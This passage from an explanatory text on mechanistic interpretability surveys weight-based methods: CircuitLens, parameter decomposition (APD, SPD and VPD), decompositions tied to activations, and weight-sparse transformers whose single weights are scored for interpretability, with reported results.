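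The graphs differed in which tokens they linked to the layer-20 feature. By weight, the most strongly connected tokens were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates the feature. On the prompt, the largest contribution came from the embedding of "all", at 8.91, followed by the layer-18 feature, at 8.03. The layer-18 feature had sensible token weights, including those for "All" and "ALL", so one could work out what the layer-20 feature does by following its connection back to the layer-18 feature.

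This is encouraging, but it covers one feature on one prompt, and the researchers don't claim that the shared connections would appear in every sentence containing "all".

A feature in layer 3 shows what each approach can miss. Neuronpedia's description, based on activating text, is "snippets of python code using matplotlib", a library for drawing graphs. It leaves out the token "receptor", which WeightLens found. This token activates the feature on its own and appears often in the texts that activate it most. The weight-based description leaves out the Python code. The weights contained a strong connection from a feature for words like "plots", but the check discarded these words because they didn't activate the layer-3 feature on their own.

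For features that depend on context, the same researchers developed CircuitLens, which traces each activation back through the attention heads and keeps only the tokens that contributed to it. It also traces the feature's effects on the text the model writes next. For example, one feature in layer 21 activates on "on" and on certain verbs, which tells us little about its purpose, but it mainly helps produce phrases like "the basis of" and "based on". Multiplying its decoder direction by the unembedding would show only its direct effect on the next token, so we can see the longer phrase only when the model writes it. Tracing 15 new tokens for each example adds about 12 GPU-hours per thousand features, and the result again depends on which texts the researchers choose.

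## Finding interpretable parts in the weights themselves

Most of the circuits described so far connect features that researchers learned from activations, so any fault in the features carries over to the circuits. Researchers can instead look for interpretable parts in the weights. They have tried splitting the matrices of an ordinary model into simple pieces, a method called parameter decomposition. They have also trained models with so few non-zero weights that a person might be able to read each weight on its own.

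### A part that reads one direction and writes another

The simplest kind of matrix has rank one, which means it is a column vector u multiplied by a row vector vᵀ. Given an input x, it outputs u scaled by the dot product v · x. The OV matrix of the made-up attention head from earlier has this form. The head has value weights v = (0, 1) and output weights u = (2, 1), so it reads the second coordinate of the stream and writes along (2, 1). Given the embedding (1, 2), it outputs 2 × (2, 1) = (4, 2).

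A rank-one part is both a piece of a circuit and a pair of features. It detects the direction v and writes along the direction u, and its weights connect the two.

We can write any matrix as a sum of rank-one parts, usually in many ways. The pentagon network, for instance, stores five features in two dimensions using a 2×5 matrix W. Singular value decomposition splits W into two parts, because W has rank two. A more natural decomposition has five parts, each of which keeps one column of W and sets the others to zero. Each part maps one feature to its direction. When only feature 1 is active, we can delete the other four parts with almost no effect on the output.

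### The methods of 2025

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed a general way to find such parts, called attribution-based parameter decomposition. They treat all the weights of a network as one long vector and write it as a sum of parts, each as large as the network itself. Training adjusts the parts to reduce three losses:

- *faithfulness*, the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts
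- *minimality*, the difference between the original output and the output of a network built from only the k parts that matter most for the current input
- *simplicity*, the sum of σᵖ over the singular values σ of the active parts, where p is between 0 and 1

The simplicity loss is lower for parts with low rank. If p is ½, a matrix with singular values 1 and 1 has a loss of 2, while a rank-one matrix of the same overall size, whose only nonzero singular value is 1.41, has a loss of 1.19.

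This method needed as much memory for each part as for the original network, and it was hard to tune because researchers had to choose k in advance. It also used gradients to estimate which parts mattered, and such estimates are often poor.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, avoided these problems by splitting each matrix separately into rank-one parts. For every part c and input x, a small trained network predicts a causal importance g_c between 0 and 1. A part with an importance of 0 should be removable, and a part with an importance of 1 should be necessary. During training, the method multiplies each part by a random number

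m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

where r_c is between 0 and 1. Necessary parts stay intact, while the others shrink by random amounts. Leaving out one auxiliary term, the loss is

‖W − Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ‖² + α D + β Σ_c |g_c|ᵖ

where D is the difference between the altered network's output and the original one, and α and β are constants. The last term keeps the importances low. Without it, the method could label every part as necessary.

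The random shrinking matters because parts can cancel each other. Suppose one part adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant parts together would miss them. But if the first part is multiplied by 0.2 and the second by 0.9, the pair contributes 0.6 − 2.7 = −2.1 instead of 0. The loss then rises unless the method marks the two parts as important.

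Both groups tested their methods on toy networks whose parts they thought they knew. On a network with five features in two dimensions, the attribution-based method found parts that had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 with the true columns but were only 89% as long. The stochastic method's parts had a similarity of 1.000 and were 99% as long. Both methods also found one part per function in the input matrix of the network described earlier, which computes 100 functions with 50 neurons.

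### Whether the answer is unique

The parts must add up to the original weights, but many different sets of parts can do this. For example, the 2 × 2 identity matrix is the sum of a part that reads and writes the first coordinate and a part that reads and writes the second. It is also the sum of two parts that read and write along the diagonals (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), or along any other pair of perpendicular directions.

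Bushnaq and colleagues tested this case by inserting an identity matrix into the middle of the toy network. Their method could have used 20 parts for the matrix but used only two of noticeable size, an advantage over learned dictionaries, which tend to split features further as they grow. Two parts are the fewest that can add up to the identity matrix, and adding more would not have reduced the loss. The directions of the two parts are still arbitrary. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that parts which are nearly always necessary together belong to one larger mechanism, here the whole matrix, so their separate directions don't matter.

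The dispute over the network with 50 neurons is harder to settle. The attribution-based method split its output matrix into 100 parts, roughly one per function. The stochastic method found 50 parts that were active together, which its developers interpret as a single mechanism. They had not been sure which result to expect, but they prefer the second because it reproduces the network's computations more cleanly, and they blame the earlier result on a badly chosen k. But when they set the penalty on importance too high, their own method also produced about one part per function, although the decomposed network's outputs then matched the original's less well. So even in a tiny network, the number of parts found depends on how much weight we give each loss.

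Researchers disagree on which quantity to split. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), which extends the stochastic method to small transformers, describes an alternative called local loss landscape decomposition. This method also looks for rarely active directions among the weights, but it reconstructs gradients for individual inputs rather than the weights themselves.

### Decomposing a language model

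In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a stronger version of the method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They still shrank the unimportant parts at random, but they also searched for the combination of shrinkages that damaged the output most and trained the decomposition to withstand it. They call this adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

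They also added a penalty on parts that are important too often, because rank-one parts of a weight matrix can be polysemantic too. One part can contain two unrelated mechanisms, one that operates when v · x is strongly positive and another that operates when it is strongly negative. They had seen signs of this in some of their decompositions.

The decomposition covered all 24 attention and MLP matrices and had room for 38,912 parts. About 10,000 were ever used, and an average of 205 were important at each position. Many attention parts spanned several heads. For example, a query part that responds to verbs such as "is" works with a key part to detect "it" followed by such a verb. A method that treats each head as a unit would split this computation.

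The model's loss was 2.72 with every part intact, compared with 2.71 for the original. It was 2.84 with random shrinking and 2.94 with only the important parts, a level the original had reached after about 12% of its training. If the other parts were unnecessary, these losses would be nearly the same, so the parts that the method labels as unimportant must still contribute something when they are all present.

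The decomposition also withstood only a limited search for damaging combinations. The divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search and 25.3 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition is not at all robust to the longer search, though they don't think complete robustness is necessarily desirable.

They also compared their decomposition of the MLP layers with transcoders. At a given level of sparsity, VPD harmed the model's predictions less under all three ways of counting active units. But they had trained VPD on the final output and the transcoders on each layer's activations. When they trained both on the same objective, VPD no longer had a clear lead, although it did better than the transcoders when tested on an objective it had not been trained on.

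### Tying the parts to activations

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, use activations to narrow down the possible decompositions. Their method pairs each part of a matrix with a feature of the residual stream. A sparse encoder, much like that of a sparse autoencoder, determines which features are active, and a part switches on only when its feature is active. If s_c is 1 for active features and 0 for the rest, the predicted output of the matrix is

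ŷ = Σ_c s_c (v_c · x) u_c

Training reduces both the error in ŷ and the error in rebuilding the stream from the features. VPD learns mainly from the model's final output, so its training signal must pass back through all the later layers. Cao and colleagues compare ŷ directly with the output of the matrix they are splitting, which should work better in deep models.

The tests covered one matrix in each of three models: an MLP input matrix in GPT-2 small, an MLP output matrix in Gemma-2-2B and an attention output matrix in Qwen-3-8B. Each decomposition had 24,576 or 36,864 parts. The baselines were VPD, VPD with the extra error at the matrix's output, and a transcoder for the single matrix.

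To measure interpretability, they showed a language model four texts on which a part was active and one on which a different part was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. To measure editing, they chose a feature from a separately trained autoencoder, deleted the parts that seemed to affect it most, and calculated what share of the total change in features fell on the chosen one. The table divides this share by the share from deleting random parts, so 1 is no better than chance.

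| Method | Odd one out: GPT-2 | Gemma | Qwen | Editing: GPT-2 | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts tied to features | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Single-matrix transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| VPD with local error | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

VPD did no better than guessing on the larger models. Cao and colleagues trained these versions of VPD themselves, on models much bigger than the one VPD's developers had used, so better settings may exist. Ignoring inputs on which a part had low importance raised VPD's score on GPT-2 to 0.53, but the scores on Gemma and Qwen stayed at 0.22 and 0.26.

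The transcoder's results are more surprising, because it matched the new method on interpretability in Qwen and beat it at editing Gemma. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder for one matrix is a special case of their formula, in which v_c both detects the feature and reads the input.

They are close partly because Cao and colleagues gave up two of the original aims. Their loss doesn't require the parts to add up to W, or the inactive parts to be removable in any combination. When they trained the transcoder's parts to add up to W, its odd-one-out score fell from 0.54 to 0.45 on GPT-2 and from 0.60 to 0.36 on Qwen. Tying parts to activations seems to make them clearer, but they may no longer be parts of the matrix in the strict sense.

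The ratios also make the edits look more precise than they are. In the best single-feature result, on Qwen, only about 5% of the total change fell on the chosen feature, though that is far better than chance with 36,864 features.

Cao and colleagues then decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 parts and looked for those involved in indirect object identification. In head 5 of layer 5, a known induction head, one query part responds to names and one key part responds to tokens that follow names. Deleting this pair from the weights suppressed the head's induction pattern. The pair can't be the whole explanation, since it would match any name with the token after any other name. Cao and colleagues say finding a part for "the token after John" may require a finer decomposition.

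### Training with almost all weights at zero

Ordinary weights are hard to take apart, but one could train a model whose weights are easier to read from the start. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights must be zero. One task they studied was closing a string in Python code with the right kind of quotation mark.

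For each task, the researchers removed as much of the model as they could while preserving its performance. The remaining circuits were, on average, about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a comparable loss. Matching the loss is important because a weaker model might have smaller circuits simply by doing less. When the researchers instead removed only the circuit, performance on the task was severely damaged.

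Zeros also give the residual stream meaningful axes, because rotating the stream generally replaces them with non-zero weights. Suppose a 2 × 2 matrix reads the first coordinate of the stream and writes it back unchanged. Its only non-zero entry is a 1 in the top left corner. If we rotate the stream by 45 degrees and adjust the matrix to match, all four entries become ½. A matrix that only reads from the stream changes less, but its row (1, 0) still becomes (0.71, 0.71). In a stream with 1,000 coordinates, a random rotation would turn a row with one non-zero weight into a row with 1,000 non-zero weights.

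The rotated model computes the same function but exceeds the limit on non-zero weights. In general, only reordering the coordinates, or rescaling them where normalization allows it, preserves the number of zeros. The same argument applies to queries, keys and values. Training under this limit therefore privileges the axes, as training with Adam does, but here we can see why a feature might line up with them. Reading a feature along one axis takes only one weight, while reading a feature along a diagonal takes several. Gao and colleagues found that activations in the residual stream also became sparser as they made the weights sparser, as we would expect if features moved towards the axes.

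This readability requires a lot of compute. If 99% of a model's weights are zero, its matrices need 100 times as many entries to hold the same number of non-zero weights, and ordinary AI chips save little time on scattered zeros. The sparse model in the study described below also predicts Python code much better than other text, with a loss of 2.34 on Python code, 3.70 on simple English stories and 4.50 on French Wikipedia.

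A more basic objection is that an ordinary model may solve the same tasks differently. In response, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, together with linear maps, called bridges, that convert each model's activations into the other's. They train for accurate text prediction even when some layers come from the sparse model and others from the dense one. If this succeeds, researchers can translate a feature of the sparse model into a direction in the dense one. Success would show that the two models represent similar information at each bridge, but the layers between bridges could still reach the same result by different steps.

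### What a single weight does

A small circuit explains what some weights do in one task, but the same weights might do something else in other texts. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a single weight has one describable role across all the text a model was trained on. They studied the MLP weights of four models: a model of Python code from Gao and colleagues in which about 99% of the weights are zero, a sparse and a dense model by Drori that share an architecture and were trained on the same stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model.

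In one study, researchers set a single weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. They gave a language model the most affected positions in the text, with eight tokens of context on either side, and it wrote up to 100 short Python functions that might describe them. One weight, for example, affects predictions when the current token is "import" or "from".

To score a description, the researchers first kept the weight only where the description applied, then only where it did not. For example, suppose the loss is 2.3400 with the weight and 2.3440 without it. If keeping the weight only where the description applies gives a loss of 2.3405, that recovers 87.5% of the weight's effect. If keeping it only where the description does not apply gives 2.3436, that recovers 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.875 and 1 − 0.10, which is 0.875. A weight passed if its best description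 scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of all positions.

With 100 attempts per weight, some descriptions will fit one sample of text by luck. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore tested each winning description on ten new samples and counted a weight as robustly interpretable only if its average score passed reliably.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Robust on new text |
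|---|---|---|
| Sparse Python model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The original scores were too high, since most of the weights that passed at first failed the stricter test. But the new samples affected the dense models much more. The share of non-zero weights that were interpretable was 1.6 times as high in Drori's sparse model as in the dense one before the stricter test, and 6.4 times as high afterwards. Random descriptions are also unlikely to pass, since one that applies to a random half of all positions would score about 0.5.

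These percentages exclude weights that are exactly zero. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that if we include them, the great majority of the sparse models' parameters have an explanation. This is not very informative, because the explanation of a zero weight is just that it does nothing. At least 85% of the nonzero weights still have no reliable description.

The dense models were also bound to do badly, because their MLP input weights connect neurons to the arbitrary coordinates of the residual stream. A fairer test would apply the same scoring to learned parts of a dense model, such as those from parameter decomposition. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim hope to do this once researchers find a suitable way to divide up a dense model's weights.

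They argue that their figures are a lower bound, because short functions of nearby tokens can't express many kinds of meaning. For example, one weight in the string-closing circuit stops the model from predicting a closing quotation mark while a string is still open. The best description that used only the current token scored −0.98, since the token alone doesn't show whether a quotation mark opens or closes a string. The score rose to 0.83 when the description could also use the previous eight tokens. The choice of language model also changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, though the order of the four models stayed the same.

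Even a perfect score shows only when a weight matters. The description of the "import" weight predicts where removing the weight changes the model's output, but not which next tokens the weight makes more likely or how it works with the other weights of its neuron.
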